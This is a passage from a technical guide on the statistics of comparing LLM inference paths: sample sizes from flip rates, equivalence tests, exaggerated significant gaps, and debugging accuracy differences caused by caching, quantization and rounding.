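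A simple average gives small benchmarks the same weight as large ones, so noise in their scores can make the average unstable. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example with three tasks, one of which has few questions. The bootstrap interval for the difference between two models' average accuracies ran from −5.9 to 1.0 points, which includes zero even though the difference was real. The paper's alternative is a Bayesian hierarchical model, which starts from a prior assumption about how accuracy varies across tasks and pulls the small task's noisy estimate towards the others. The resulting average is more stable but depends partly on the prior, which the analyst should choose before seeing the scores.

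## Choosing the sample size and reading a result that is not significant

A test on too few questions will usually miss a real accuracy gap. Before running a comparison, an analyst can estimate how many questions it needs from the flip rate, p, and the smallest accuracy gap worth detecting, d. Both are fractions, so half a percentage point is 0.005.

### The sample-size formula

If the paths are equally accurate, the gap measured on N questions has a standard error of √(p/N), as in McNemar's test. If the true gap is d, the standard error is slightly smaller, √((p − d²)/N).

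The test calls a gap significant when it exceeds z1 standard errors, with z1 = 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 percent threshold. The power is 80 percent if the true gap lies another z2 = 0.84 standard errors beyond that point. For 90 percent power, z2 is 1.28. The two requirements add up to

d = z1·√(p/N) + z2·√((p − d²)/N)

and solving for N gives

N = (z1·√p + z2·√(p − d²))² / d²

SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, a manual page for the statistics software, credits this formula to Connor (1987). According to the manual, the formula tends to give a sample size slightly larger than needed, while an older formula by Miettinen is a little more accurate but can give one that is too small.

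With a flip rate of 3 percent and a gap of half a point, N is about 9,400. The d² under the root hardly matters for small gaps, so a simpler rule is N ≈ 7.85 × p/d². Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of questions. The flip rates in this table, apart from the 3 percent, come from the comparisons of Kübler and colleagues:

| Flip rate | Questions for a 0.5-point gap | Questions for a 1-point gap | Smallest gap detectable on GSM8K (1,319 questions) |
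|---|---|---|---|
| 1.31% (same command run twice) | 4,110 | 1,030 | 0.9 points |
| 3% | 9,420 | 2,350 | 1.3 points |
| 4.18% (8-bit cache, 70-billion-parameter model) | 13,100 | 3,280 | 1.6 points |
| 9.03% (8-bit cache, 8-billion-parameter model) | 28,300 | 7,090 | 2.3 points |

A Bonferroni correction for nine tests raises z1 to 2.77. At a 3 percent flip rate, detecting the half-point gap then takes about 15,700 questions, and the smallest gap detectable on GSM8K rises to 1.7 points.

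The formula assumes independent questions. If several questions share a passage, or several seeds share a question, the required N is multiplied by the design effect. Ignoring the pairing by using a formula for independent samples inflates N far more. For two scores near 50 percent, that formula gives about 157,000 questions per path to detect a half-point gap, almost 17 times the paired number.

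### Estimating the flip rate in advance

Published comparisons give a starting value for the flip rate. Kübler and colleagues measured rates of 2.4 to 2.8 percent for changes of engine or hardware, 3 to 9 percent for 8-bit versions of their models, and 11 to 13 percent for working 4-bit versions. The rate also depends on the benchmark, and with the 8-bit cache on the smaller model it ranged from 4.2 percent on GPQA to 15.9 percent on MATH.

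A small trial run gives a poor estimate of the flip rate. Three flips in 100 questions are compatible with a true rate from 0.6 to 8.5 percent, so detecting a half-point gap could take from about 1,900 to 27,000 questions.

It is better to start the main run and update p during it, using a program that reports the total number of flips but hides how many favored each path. If the paths are equally good, the total does not help predict how the flips split, so changing N based on the total does not add false alarms, whereas changing N after seeing the split does.

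### Why more flips make the same gap harder to detect

If the accuracy gap stays the same, more flips make it harder to detect. McNemar's test uses only the flips, but the extra ones must cancel each other, so they add only noise. Suppose one path gets 50 more answers right than the other on 10,000 questions. With 100 flips, the split is 75 to 25, and the gap is 50/√100 = 5 standard errors from zero. With 900 flips, the split is 475 to 425, and the same gap is only 50/√900 = 1.67 standard errors, which is not significant.

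More flips make a gap easier to detect if they split in the same proportion. A 60-to-40 split is 2 standard errors from an even split and a 540-to-360 split is 6, but on the same number of questions the second accuracy gap is also nine times as large. Kübler and colleagues conclude that working out how many questions are needed to detect a 0.2-point loss requires knowing the flip rate.

### Comparing the actual number with the required one

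*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses the formula to check published gaps. Its resolution ratio is the actual number of questions divided by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80 percent power. A comparison with a ratio below 1 counts as unresolved.

Kotawala compared five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, using per-question grades from a public leaderboard. Of the 40 pairwise comparisons, 11 were unresolved: all seven with gaps of two points or less, and four of the ten with gaps between two and five points. Every larger gap was resolved.

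One unresolved pair was nominally significant. On 10,042 questions about everyday situations, Gemma-7B beat Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points, with flips splitting 295 to 249. The asymptotic p-value is 0.049 and the exact one is 0.054. The resolution ratio is about 0.5, so resolving a gap of that size takes about 20,000 questions. A result near the significance threshold is always unresolved, because a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a gap of 1.96 standard errors and a ratio of 1 requires 2.80.

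For a single pair, the ratio adds nothing to the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges, and a low ratio does not show that the models are equal. Its advantage is that it translates the evidence into a number of questions. These are the ratios for three comparisons of execution paths:

| Comparison | Questions used | Resolution ratio | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit cache, 8-billion-parameter model | 25,282 | 2.2 | 11,400 |
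| 8-bit cache, 70-billion-parameter model | 20,282 | 0.5 | 40,100 |
| Recomputed against cached answers | 500 | 0.4 | 1,300 |

Kotawala also warns about a shortcut that gives only about half the number of questions needed. The analyst takes a sample size from a calculator for independent groups and multiplies it by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two systems' grades. For accuracies of 65 and 60 percent and a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 736 × 0.7 = 515 questions, while the paired formula gives 1,028. The shortcut's result is too low because the 736 allows for the noise in one score, but a difference between two scores contains the noise of both. With 515 questions, the test would detect the gap only about half the time.

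Kotawala attributes the 736 to a textbook formula by Cohen, the program G*Power and the R package pwr, but seems to have mixed up two pwr functions. The two-group function, `pwr.2p.test`, includes the missing factor of two and returns about 1,471, while the one-group function returns 736. Calculating the sample size from the flip rate avoids the problem, because that rate already reflects both paths' noise and the correlation between them.

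### Trimming a benchmark to the questions that flip

Questions that never flip take computing time but don't affect McNemar's test, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip. To find them in MMLU-Pro, they ran the 8-billion-parameter baseline ten times with slightly random decoding and counted how often it solved each question. The grade never changed on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. They then compared two optimized versions with the baseline on a trimmed set, whose size they give as 6,807, although removing 5,604 questions should leave 6,428.

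| Version | Flips on all 12,032 questions | Flips on the trimmed 6,807 | Share of flips kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 2,472 (20.5%) | 2,116 (31.1%) | 86% |
| 8-bit cache | 1,864 (15.5%) | 1,662 (24.4%) | 89% |

Each comparison on the trimmed set needs 43 percent fewer answers, but the ten preliminary runs require about 120,000 answers. Trimming saves only about 5,200 answers for each configuration tested afterwards, so it takes about 23 configurations to make up for the preliminary runs.

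Trimming can hide an accuracy loss because it removes the questions that the baseline always solves, and a fault may make one path fail on those questions. In these two comparisons, the removed questions contained 356 and 202 flips. Before a release, it is safer to run the chosen configuration on the full benchmark, or at least to keep a random sample of the stable questions.

The choice of questions must also not depend on the runs being compared. If an analyst kept only the questions that the baseline run answered correctly and reused that run in the test, the baseline would score 100 percent and every difference in correctness would count against the other configuration. Kübler and colleagues avoided this by using separate runs to choose the questions.

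If the removed questions contribute no net difference, the gap is also 1.77 times as large on the trimmed set as on the full benchmark, because the same net loss is divided by 6,807 questions instead of 12,032. An equivalence margin chosen for the full benchmark has to be multiplied by the same factor.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (2026) describes how researchers in the life and natural sciences routinely report a non-significant result as "no difference", although a study can also miss a real difference because it is too small.

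Gupta and Pow's robot-control model plans each movement by refining random noise, normally over ten denoising steps. They tested whether two steps are enough. In a simulation with a slightly displaced camera, both schedules succeeded from 66 percent of 50 starting states. The observed difference was zero, but its 90 percent interval ran from −9.2 to +9.2 points. On 250 states, two steps succeeded 70.0 percent of the time and ten steps 64.8 percent, and the interval, from 1.4 to 9.3 points, excluded zero.

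### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

To show that a new path is good enough, the analyst has to reverse the null hypothesis. In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that the new path is worse than the baseline by at least a margin m. If the analyst rejects it, they can conclude that the new path is worse by less than m, if it is worse at all. An equivalence test must also reject the hypothesis that the new path is better by m or more. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard procedure, two one-sided tests, in which the analyst claims equivalence only if both tests are significant.

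An engineer who wants to turn on a faster path needs a non-inferiority test, because a higher score would be welcome. Someone who claims that a cache makes no difference to accuracy needs an equivalence test.

For paired right-or-wrong grades, Tango's test statistic is

Z = (c − b + N·m) / s

where s is the standard error that c − b would have if the new path were worse by exactly m. The new path is non-inferior at the 5 percent level if Z exceeds 1.645.

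A confidence interval gives the same answer. The new path is non-inferior if the 90 percent interval for its accuracy minus the baseline's lies entirely above −m, and the two paths are equivalent if the interval lies entirely between −m and +m. A 90 percent interval leaves 5 percent on each side, which matches running each test at the 5 percent level. The two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons because the new path cannot be both worse by m and better by m.

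If no question flips, non-inferiority requires more than 2.71 × (1 − m)/m questions, which is 268 for a margin of one point.

When some answers flip between the two paths, non-inferiority and equivalence tests need about as many questions as a test for a gap. If the paths are equally accurate, 80 percent power takes about 6.2 × p/m² questions for non-inferiority and 8.6 × p/m² for equivalence, where p is the flip rate and m is the margin. At a 3 percent flip rate and a half-point margin, that is 7,400 and 10,300 questions. At the same flip rate, an equivalence test on all 1,319 GSM8K questions with a one-point margin has only about a 35 percent chance of success, even if the paths are equally accurate.

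The two kinds of test can give any combination of results. Here positive numbers are losses compared with the baseline, and the margin is one point:

| Comparison | Loss (points) | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, one GPU instead of eight | −0.01 | −0.17 to 0.15 | no | yes |
| 70B model, 8-bit weights and activations | 0.61 | 0.37 to 0.84 | yes | yes |
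| 8B model, 8-bit cache | 0.79 | 0.48 to 1.10 | yes | no |
| Cached instead of recomputed answers, 500 questions | −1.2 | −2.5 to −0.1 | no | no |

The intervals are Wald intervals, except the last, which is Tango's. The significance column uses the exact two-sided test at 5 percent, which is stricter than a 90 percent interval, so the last row is not significant although its interval just excludes zero. Neither the GPU comparison nor the 500-question comparison is significant, but only the GPU comparison is evidence that the change is harmless.

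### A worked example: two denoising steps instead of ten

Without the displaced camera, Gupta and Pow's robot model succeeded about 95 percent of the time. They fixed a non-inferiority margin of five points beforehand, which is roughly what 100 paired starting states can resolve at that success rate. They tested two released versions of the model, the original and one called Optional-IDM:

| Version | Starting states | Ten steps | Two steps | 90% interval, two steps minus ten | Smallest whole-point margin cleared |
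|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 95% | 96% | −2.6 to 5.0 | 3 |
| Optional-IDM | 100 | 95% | 95% | −4.1 to 4.1 | 5 |
| Optional-IDM | 500 | 96.4% | 96.6% | −1.4 to 1.8 | 2 |

With 100 states, both versions pass at the planned margin of five points. At a margin of three points, the original still passes but Optional-IDM fails, even though its two schedules had identical scores. The interval matches Tango's formula for four flips, two in each direction. With 500 states, Optional-IDM passes even at a margin of two points.

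The sample-size formula explains the pattern. Suppose the schedules are equally good and about 5 percent of states flip, roughly the rate in the 500-state run. A test on 100 states then has about a 72 percent chance of clearing a five-point margin and about a 38 percent chance of clearing a three-point margin. A test on 500 states has about a 64 percent chance of clearing a two-point margin.

The 100-state result for Optional-IDM also depends on one of the ten tasks that the states come from. Without the task most favourable to two steps, the lower end of the interval falls to −6.5 points, outside even the planned margin. Gupta and Pow therefore call the 500-state comparison the firmer evidence, though it covers only one version of the model and one noise seed.

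They planned only the five-point margin. Reading off a smaller margin afterwards is legitimate as a statement about the interval, because a 90 percent interval that excludes a loss of two points also excludes every larger loss. But the decision about how large a loss is acceptable has to come first. Gupta and Pow point out that a five-point margin would let a 5 percent failure rate double, so they report every interval for readers to judge.

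### Significant gaps from small samples are too large

On a small benchmark, only a large measured gap can pass the significance test. If the true gap is small, chance must have exaggerated any measured gap that passes.

Suppose the true gap is 0.5 points and the flip rate is 3 percent. The table uses a normal approximation, which is rough for 500 questions because only about 15 would flip.

| Questions | Chance of a significant result | Smallest significant gap (points) | Average significant gap (points) |
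|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 1.52 | 1.88 |
| 1,319 | 18% | 0.93 | 1.19 |
| 4,700 | 51% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 9,400 | 80% | 0.35 | 0.56 |

On GSM8K, a significant result would overstate this gap by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 500 questions, about one significant result in 20 would also favour the wrong path.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) uses the term type M (magnitude) error for a significant estimate that overstates the true effect, and type S (sign) error for one with the wrong sign. At 80 percent power, significant estimates overstate the true effect by a factor of only 1.12 on average. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50 percent, and wrong signs become a problem below about 10 percent.

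In a survey of 2,972 people, the most attractive parents had daughters 56 percent of the time and other parents 48 percent, a statistically significant difference of 8 points. Other research on birth ratios suggests the true difference is well under one point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a survey this size would have a 19 percent chance of being in the wrong direction, and would on average be about eight times the true difference.

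The calculation needs a plausible value for the true gap. Gelman and Carlin argue that this value should come from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may already be exaggerated. The same caution applies to any sample size based on an observed gap, including the resolution ratio. For a change that should not affect accuracy, the four lossless comparisons by Kübler and colleagues, which had gaps of 0.01 to 0.14 points on 25,282 questions, are a reasonable guide.

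Gelman and Carlin also object to planning a study around the smallest gap that would matter, because the true gap may be even smaller. Their objection is a good reason to plan for more questions if a paper will report the size of the gap. It has little force for a release decision, because missing a gap too small to matter does no harm.

Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, wrote that he would not typically use these calculations because he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, since the 2014 article recommends them both before and after data collection. The calculations still show why a significant gap from a few hundred questions is a poor estimate of the true gap. Running the same two configurations on fresh questions and reporting the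 new gap, whether or not it is significant, removes the exaggeration that comes from reporting only significant gaps.

### Significant gaps that are too small to matter

With enough questions, a test will detect any real gap, however small. At a 3 percent flip rate, about 940,000 questions would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 percentage points, which is one answer in 2,000. The p-value would not show whether a gap that small matters.

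How much accuracy loss is acceptable depends on what the user gains in return. Kübler and colleagues note that an optimized model can be worth using despite some loss of accuracy. Gupta and Pow's two-step schedule cut the time for each plan from 202 to about 93 milliseconds, and some users would accept a small loss for that speedup. The 0.61-point loss of the 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights and activations is real, but a user with a one-point margin could accept it.

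The margin should also reflect how often the model already fails. Few users would notice a drop from 50 to 49 percent accuracy on a hard benchmark, but a drop from 98 to 97 percent increases the number of errors by half.

Small losses can also add up. If an engineer compares each new release with the one before it and accepts any loss below one point, accuracy could fall by almost ten points over ten releases without any release failing the test. Comparing every release with the original baseline prevents this.

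## Finding the cause of a gap that survives the tests

A small p-value does not show why one path did better, because a bug, a cut-off answer and a rounding error can all produce the same b and c, so finding the cause is more like debugging than statistics.

### Rival causes and a check for each

| Possible cause | How it makes a gap | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault | One path computes something wrongly | Repeat the comparison on another engine and on another version of the same engine |
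| Different inputs or masks | One path reads other tokens or positions, or ignores part of the text | Compare the token IDs, then compare the next-token logits in FP32 |
| Truncation | The token limit cuts off more answers on one path | Raise the limit, and count the unfinished answers among the flips |
| Scorer | The grader misreads the format that one path uses more often | Grade the saved text with a second extractor, and read the flips |
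| Loss of precision | One path keeps fewer bits | Restore the precision of one component at a time |
| Order of rounding | Both paths keep the same bits but add in a different order | Run both paths in FP32, and measure how close to a tie the first changed token was |

Chodavarapu and Xu chose the last explanation. Truncation and scoring are worth checking first, because both are easy to check and both have changed scores by tens of points in Verma's runs. If the wrong answer was unfinished in most of the questions that only one configuration got right, the token limit is the likely cause, regardless of the p-value.

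### A 39-point drop that was probably a bug

Kübler and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost 39 points with 4-bit weights in vLLM 0.10.0 but far less in a spot check in Transformers, so they suspect a bug in vLLM. Their other results support this, because the same format lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by only 1.73 points and Mistral Small's by 0.87.

The flips also don't look like the result of lost precision. A model with slightly rounded weights should lose mostly questions that the original only just solved. The published flip rate and gap imply that about 9,380 answers went from right to wrong and about 1,380 from wrong to right. The 4-bit path thus solved 19 percent of the questions that the baseline solved and 16 percent of those that the baseline failed, so its successes were almost unrelated to the baseline's.

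Kübler and colleagues suggest that developers who add a faster kernel to an engine run the paired tests before and after the change. A significant drop in accuracy points to a mistake in the new code.

Bugs in cache handling can be just as damaging. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a May 2025 report in vLLM's public bug tracker (issue 18055) in which accuracy fell from roughly 78 to 60 percent when prefix caching, the reuse of cached work across requests, interacted with the code that recomputes prompts. A second report, from January 2026, describes a request that returned different text depending on whether it hit the cache. This occurred on AMD's GPU software and did not reproduce on NVIDIA's, which suggests a platform-specific fault. Both issues closed without a systematic study, so the cause of the 18-point drop remains unproven. A fault is more likely than ordinary rounding, though,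 because the largest average effect of cache reuse in the controlled comparisons below is 1.2 points.

An engineer who sees such a drop can turn the cache off, then turn it back on and change the engine version. The version matters because engines change quickly. In *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, Luu (2026) counts 1,918 changes merged into vLLM in June 2026. The project runs accuracy checks before each release, but it supports more than 1,000 model architectures, so the checks may miss a fault that affects only a few of them.

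Reading the documentation is a poor substitute for running the check. Two of the studies below found that prefix caching changes the text of a third or more of answers in some setups, although vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes the feature as "almost a free lunch" that "won't change model outputs".

### Inputs, positions and masks

Two inference paths can start from the same prompt but give the model different inputs. With a cache, the software passes the model only the newest token, so it must also supply that token's position and a mask that determines which earlier text the token can use. A position that is off by one, or a mask that covers the wrong tokens, can change the answer without raising an error.

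A server can also reuse the wrong cached work. vLLM cuts prompts into blocks and identifies each one by a hash, a short code computed from the block's tokens and the hash of the block before it. Two different prefixes could in theory share a hash, and the server would then continue from someone else's text. For servers with several customers, vLLM's documentation recommends a safer hash function, SHA-256, which adds about 6 milliseconds for a prompt of 50,000 tokens.

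Running both configurations in higher precision separates rounding from faults such as a wrong mask, because it shrinks rounding errors but doesn't fix the mask. Lorup compared the next-token logits from a cache built during generation with those from a cache recomputed from the same tokens. The largest difference for a typical question was 0.44 logits in BF16 and 0.0001 in FP32. If two paths still differ by tenths of a logit in FP32, they are not doing the same calculation.

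### Lower precision or different arithmetic

Quantization can lower accuracy by making the stored values less precise or by making the engine use different kernels. *Same Request, Different Answer* separated these causes for a related problem, how sensitive a 4-bit model is to cache reuse. It expanded the 4-bit weights into a 16-bit file, which preserved the rounded values almost exactly but made the engine use its 16-bit kernels. Cache reuse changed the model's course of action in 81.9 percent of tool-use tasks with the 4-bit kernels and in 33.4 percent with the expanded file, close to the original 16-bit model's 37.5 percent. Most of the extra sensitivity therefore came from the kernels.

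The study found a plausible cause in the engine's code. On the GPU it used, llama.cpp multiplies quantized weights with one kernel for calls of up to eight tokens and another for longer calls. Generated tokens enter the cache one at a time, while recomputation processes them in large groups, so the two paths use different kernels. Both kernels first round the intermediate results to 8 bits, so a tiny difference between the paths can make a value round differently.

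The same control would work for an accuracy gap. If the loss persists with the expanded file, the rounded weights are the cause. If it disappears, the cause is the engine's arithmetic, and another engine may avoid the loss.

### What rounding looks like at the first changed token

Because rounding changes a token only at a near-tie, the best evidence is at the first token on which two runs differ. Up to that point, both have read the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* recorded the five most probable tokens at every position while Qwen2.5-7B worked through 80 tool-use tasks. It measured the top token's lead over the runner-up on both paths:

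| Weights | Tokens with a lead below 0.1 logits | Typical change in the lead from reusing the cache | Typical lead where the token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.6% | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| 8-bit | 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.091 |
| 4-bit | 0.6% | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 3-bit | 0.6% | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The last two columns are medians, in logits. They stay close together in every format, as expected if rounding is the cause, because a token changes when its lead is about as small as the disturbance. The table also shows that quantized models diverge more often because the disturbance is about five times as large, while near-ties are no more common.

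With saved logits, anyone can check how far the top token led the runner-up at the first token where the two configurations' outputs differ. If most of these leads were a few hundredths of a logit, rounding is enough to explain the changes. A lead of 5 logits makes the top token about 150 times as probable as the runner-up, and rounding would almost never reverse that order.

### The FP32 experiment

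Chodavarapu and Xu tested the rounding explanation on 600 questions per model, generating 32 tokens on each path in FP16 and again in FP32. FP32 can represent every FP16 number exactly, so the model's weights were the same in both formats.

In FP16, the two paths chose different tokens at 1.0 to 1.2 percent of positions. In FP32, they chose the same token at every position, and the KL divergence between their probabilities fell from about 0.11 to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. This is good evidence that limited precision caused the token changes in this experiment, because a wrong mask would have changed tokens in FP32 too.

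The experiment has no accuracy results, and 32 tokens, or about 25 words, would be too short for most solutions. The claim that rounding caused the accuracy gap therefore depends on the FP32 experiment and the accuracy runs showing the same phenomenon, and their FP16 results are very different:

| | FP32 experiment, FP16 half | Accuracy runs, also FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 32 tokens | 128 tokens |
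| Average KL divergence | 0.11 to 0.12 | 10.7 to 12.8 |
| Difference between the paths | 1.0 to 1.2% of tokens | every output |
| Accuracy reported | no | yes |

The KL divergence is about 100 times as large in the accuracy runs. Some of the increase is expected once the texts have diverged, and longer answers give them more time to diverge.

Answer length cannot explain why the outputs differ so early, because both experiments include the first generated token. In the short experiment, 1.15 percent of LLaMA-2's tokens changed, an average of 0.37 per 32-token answer, so at least 63 percent of its questions had no changed tokens. In the accuracy runs, the median position of the first difference was zero for all three models, so at least half of the pairs already differed at the first token.

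The total number of divergent answers does not fit either. If each token had a 1.15 percent chance of changing, about 77 percent of 128-token answers would diverge, typically around token 60, but Chodavarapu and Xu found divergence in all 31,500 pairs. Two thirds of those pairs used random sampling, where out-of-step random seeds could change the first token without any numerical difference. But the greedy runs also diverged every time, with KL values about as high.

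Their layer-by-layer measurements raise the same doubt. They compared the two paths' internal states using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. The states were identical after the prompt, but at decoding step 1 the first-layer similarity was 0.49 for LLaMA-2 and 0.015 for Mistral. They put the typical rounding error of the underlying sums at 0.036 percent, and two vectors that differ by that much have a similarity above 0.9999999. A far simpler explanation for 0.015 is that the two paths were processing different tokens or positions at that step.

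The paper's headline claim that FP32 reduces the divergence by "eight orders of magnitude" also mixes the two experiments, because it divides the KL from the accuracy runs by the FP32 value from the short ones. Within the short experiment, FP32 reduces the divergence by a factor of four to five million, or between six and seven orders of magnitude. The correction does not weaken the conclusion for those 32 tokens.

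### An implementation difference is a hypothesis

The two paths in the accuracy runs may have differed in something besides the order of rounding, which would reconcile the two experiments. Only a rerun or a look at the code could confirm this.

The analysis might have misaligned the two paths' records by one step. Nearly every pair would then seem to diverge immediately, with huge KL values and unrelated internal states. The answers and their grades would be unchanged, so the accuracy gap would need a separate explanation.

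The hand-written generation loop might have given one path a wrong position, mask or seed, which could change the answers. A fault that damaged the uncached path would be consistent with all three models scoring about equally badly without the cache, but the 128-token limit could also have made their scores similar.

FP16 also cannot represent a number above 65,504. If a sum overflowed on only one path, the fault would disappear in FP32 and look like rounding error, but the order of additions would not be the cause.

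The FP32 result is the evidence against an implementation difference. Chodavarapu and Xu describe that experiment as a rerun of the full inference pipeline, and if it used the same code, a wrong mask or position should have shown up there. But the experiment's FP16 half does not behave like the accuracy runs, so the experiment can rule out errors only in the code it ran. This short experiment may also have fed both paths the same text at every step, which would keep the KL divergence low but leave the early divergence in the accuracy runs unexplained.

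The intervention experiments do not distinguish between the explanations either. Copying internal states from the cached path into the uncached one did not make the two agree, and the paper concludes by elimination that the difference lies in the cache. But copying states would probably also fail to correct a mask or position error that recurs at every step.

### What later studies found

Three later studies compared reused with recomputed work and kept the grades for every question, but none repeats the original comparison exactly. Chodavarapu and Xu's uncached path recomputes the whole text for every new token. The later studies use a cache within each answer and vary only whether the text before the answer comes from an existing cache or a fresh computation, so an effect specific to recomputing at every step would not appear in their results.

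| Study | Model and precision | Questions | Outputs that diverged | Right only with reused cache | Right only when recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Same Request, Different Answer* | Qwen2.5-7B, 16-bit | 200 | 3.5% | 0 | 0 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 200 | 44.5% | 1 | 3 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 500 | 45.4% | 9 | 3 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B, 4-bit | 200 | 48.0% | 1 | 0 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, 3-bit | 200 | 48.0% | 2 | 1 |
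| Verma | Qwen3-8B | 1,000 | 46.9% | 14 | 15 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 | 43.3% | 29 | 20 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 1,000 | 33.9% | 11 | 11 |
| Lorup | 14B Qwen2.5 variant, BF16 | 200 | 83.0% | 9 | 11 |
| | 14B Qwen2.5 variant, FP32 | 200 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Lorup's questions come from GPQA, and all the others come from GSM8K. Verma's flip counts are calculated from published averages over five separate sets of 200 questions.

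**Cache reuse in llama.cpp.** The first row of *Same Request, Different Answer* is the closest to the original study, because it also uses 16-bit arithmetic on GSM8K. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only seven of 200 answers diverged and none changed its grade, so both paths scored 183. Tango's interval for the gap runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points, which includes a bias of one point but excludes the three to five points that Chodavarapu and Xu found for Mistral.

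Quantization raised the divergence to between 41.5 and 48 percent. The lower figure comes from a separate 200-question run in 4 bits. Over the five configurations in the table, 13 answers were correct only with the cache and 7 only without it (p = 0.26). The cache's net advantage was 0.46 points, with an interval from −0.15 to +1.15 points. This rules out a sizeable loss from caching on these questions, but not a gain of up to about a point.

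Verma turned prefix caching in vLLM on and off for three models. Turning it on changed average accuracy by −0.10 points for Qwen3-8B, +0.90 for Llama-3.1-8B and zero for Qwen3.5-9B. These changes are smaller than the standard deviations across the five sets of questions, which were 0.66, 1.43 and 0.55 points. Llama's result looks the most like a bias, with 29 answers flipping between right and wrong in one direction and 20 in the other, but a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Verma also warns that an average near zero does not mean that nothing changed, since between 1.1 and 2.0 percent of all answers went from right to wrong when caching was on.

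Lorup's model writes three attempts at a problem, merges them and then answers. The comparison between the cache built during generation and a recomputed one starts where the model begins merging.

In BF16, the live and recomputed caches differed on every question, typically by about 1.2 percent. The next token was still the same every time, and the first difference in the text came between 4 and 453 tokens later, with a median of 88. Overall, 166 texts, 49 final answers and 20 grades changed. The live cache scored 93 and the recomputed one 95 (p = 0.82). BF16 rounds more coarsely than FP16, so rounding alone should not make FP16 pairs diverge sooner than the BF16 pairs did, yet most of Chodavarapu and Xu's pairs diverged at once.

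Changing a model's precision can also change the text it generates. When Lorup let the model generate freely in BF16 and then in FP32, the two runs produced the same text on only one of 200 questions, so a difference between them could have come from the text instead of the arithmetic. For the FP32 comparison, Lorup therefore saved the 200 texts from the BF16 run and fed those tokens to both paths at both precisions. In FP32, the caches still differed by about 0.0004 percent, but no text, answer or grade changed, and both paths scored 92.

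Lorup also swapped the two paths' complete caches. Each run then continued with the other path's text on all 24 divergent questions tested, and on all 43 in a second trial with a later version of the model. Chodavarapu and Xu had called for this kind of direct test. It shows that the cache carries the difference, but not which operation creates it. Raising the precision changes every calculation at once, so Lorup does not claim to have isolated the order of addition as the cause.

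Across the three studies, 76 flips favour the reused cache and 64 go against it. A fair coin would split 140 tosses at least that unevenly about 35 percent of the time. Over 4,500 answers per path, the reused cache's net advantage is 0.27 points, with a rough interval from −0.25 to +0.78. The interval is somewhat too narrow because the same GSM8K questions recur across models. Still, it puts any average bias in these setups well below the 1.1 to 4.8 points in Chodavarapu and Xu's eight significant conditions.

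*Same Request, Different Answer* describes its result as a refinement of the earlier study, not a refutation. It notes that the earlier study used other models and questions, and adds that "a directional effect may well be real for their configuration". That reading is fair, since Mistral's lead is too large to be explained by chance even after counting each question once. The later studies make it unlikely that rounding generally favours the cached path, but they cannot show what happened in the earlier runs.

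### The experiment that would decide

The missing experiment would compare accuracy with the cache on and off, in both FP16 and FP32. It would run each of the three original models twice in each of these four configurations, using the same prompt and greedy decoding on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. That makes 24 passes and about 31,700 answers, half as many as in the original study, though each answer would take longer to produce without a cache.

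The token limit should be high enough that nearly every answer finishes. With deterministic greedy decoding, an answer's first 128 tokens are the same whether generation stops there or continues. The experimenter can therefore reproduce the results under the old limit without another run by cutting the saved answers at 128 tokens and grading them again.

The main explanations predict different patterns:

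| Explanation | FP16, cut at 128 tokens | FP16, full answers | FP32, full answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding makes the cached path more accurate | gap | gap | no gap |
| Rounding makes cached answers shorter, so more of them fit | gap | no gap | no gap |
| The code treats the two paths differently | gap | probably a gap | probably a gap |
| Rounding changes answers in both directions equally | no gap | no gap | no gap |

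The analysis starts with the self-reruns, because the flips are hard to attribute to the cache if a path does not reproduce its own text.

A gap that is significant in FP16 but not in FP32 does not show that precision matters, because the FP32 result might have narrowly missed the threshold. The analyst should test the change in the gap directly. This means calculating the cached grade minus the uncached grade for each question at each precision, subtracting the FP32 difference from the FP16 difference, and applying the sign-flip permutation test to the results. Lorup made this comparison on 200 questions and found a change of one point, with an interval nine points wide. At the same flip rate, 1,319 questions would narrow the interval to about 3.5 points, enough to detect an effect the size of Mistral's but not one of half a point.

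Two additions would help locate a code difference if one exists. The experimenter could rerun both paths through the standard generation function in Transformers, which can switch the cache on and off. If the gap appears only in the hand-written loop, the loop is responsible. The experimenter could also save the two highest logits at every step. Differences of a few hundredths between the two at the first changed tokens would support rounding as the cause. Differences of several logits would mean that the paths received different input, and comparing their token IDs, positions and masks at that step would show where.
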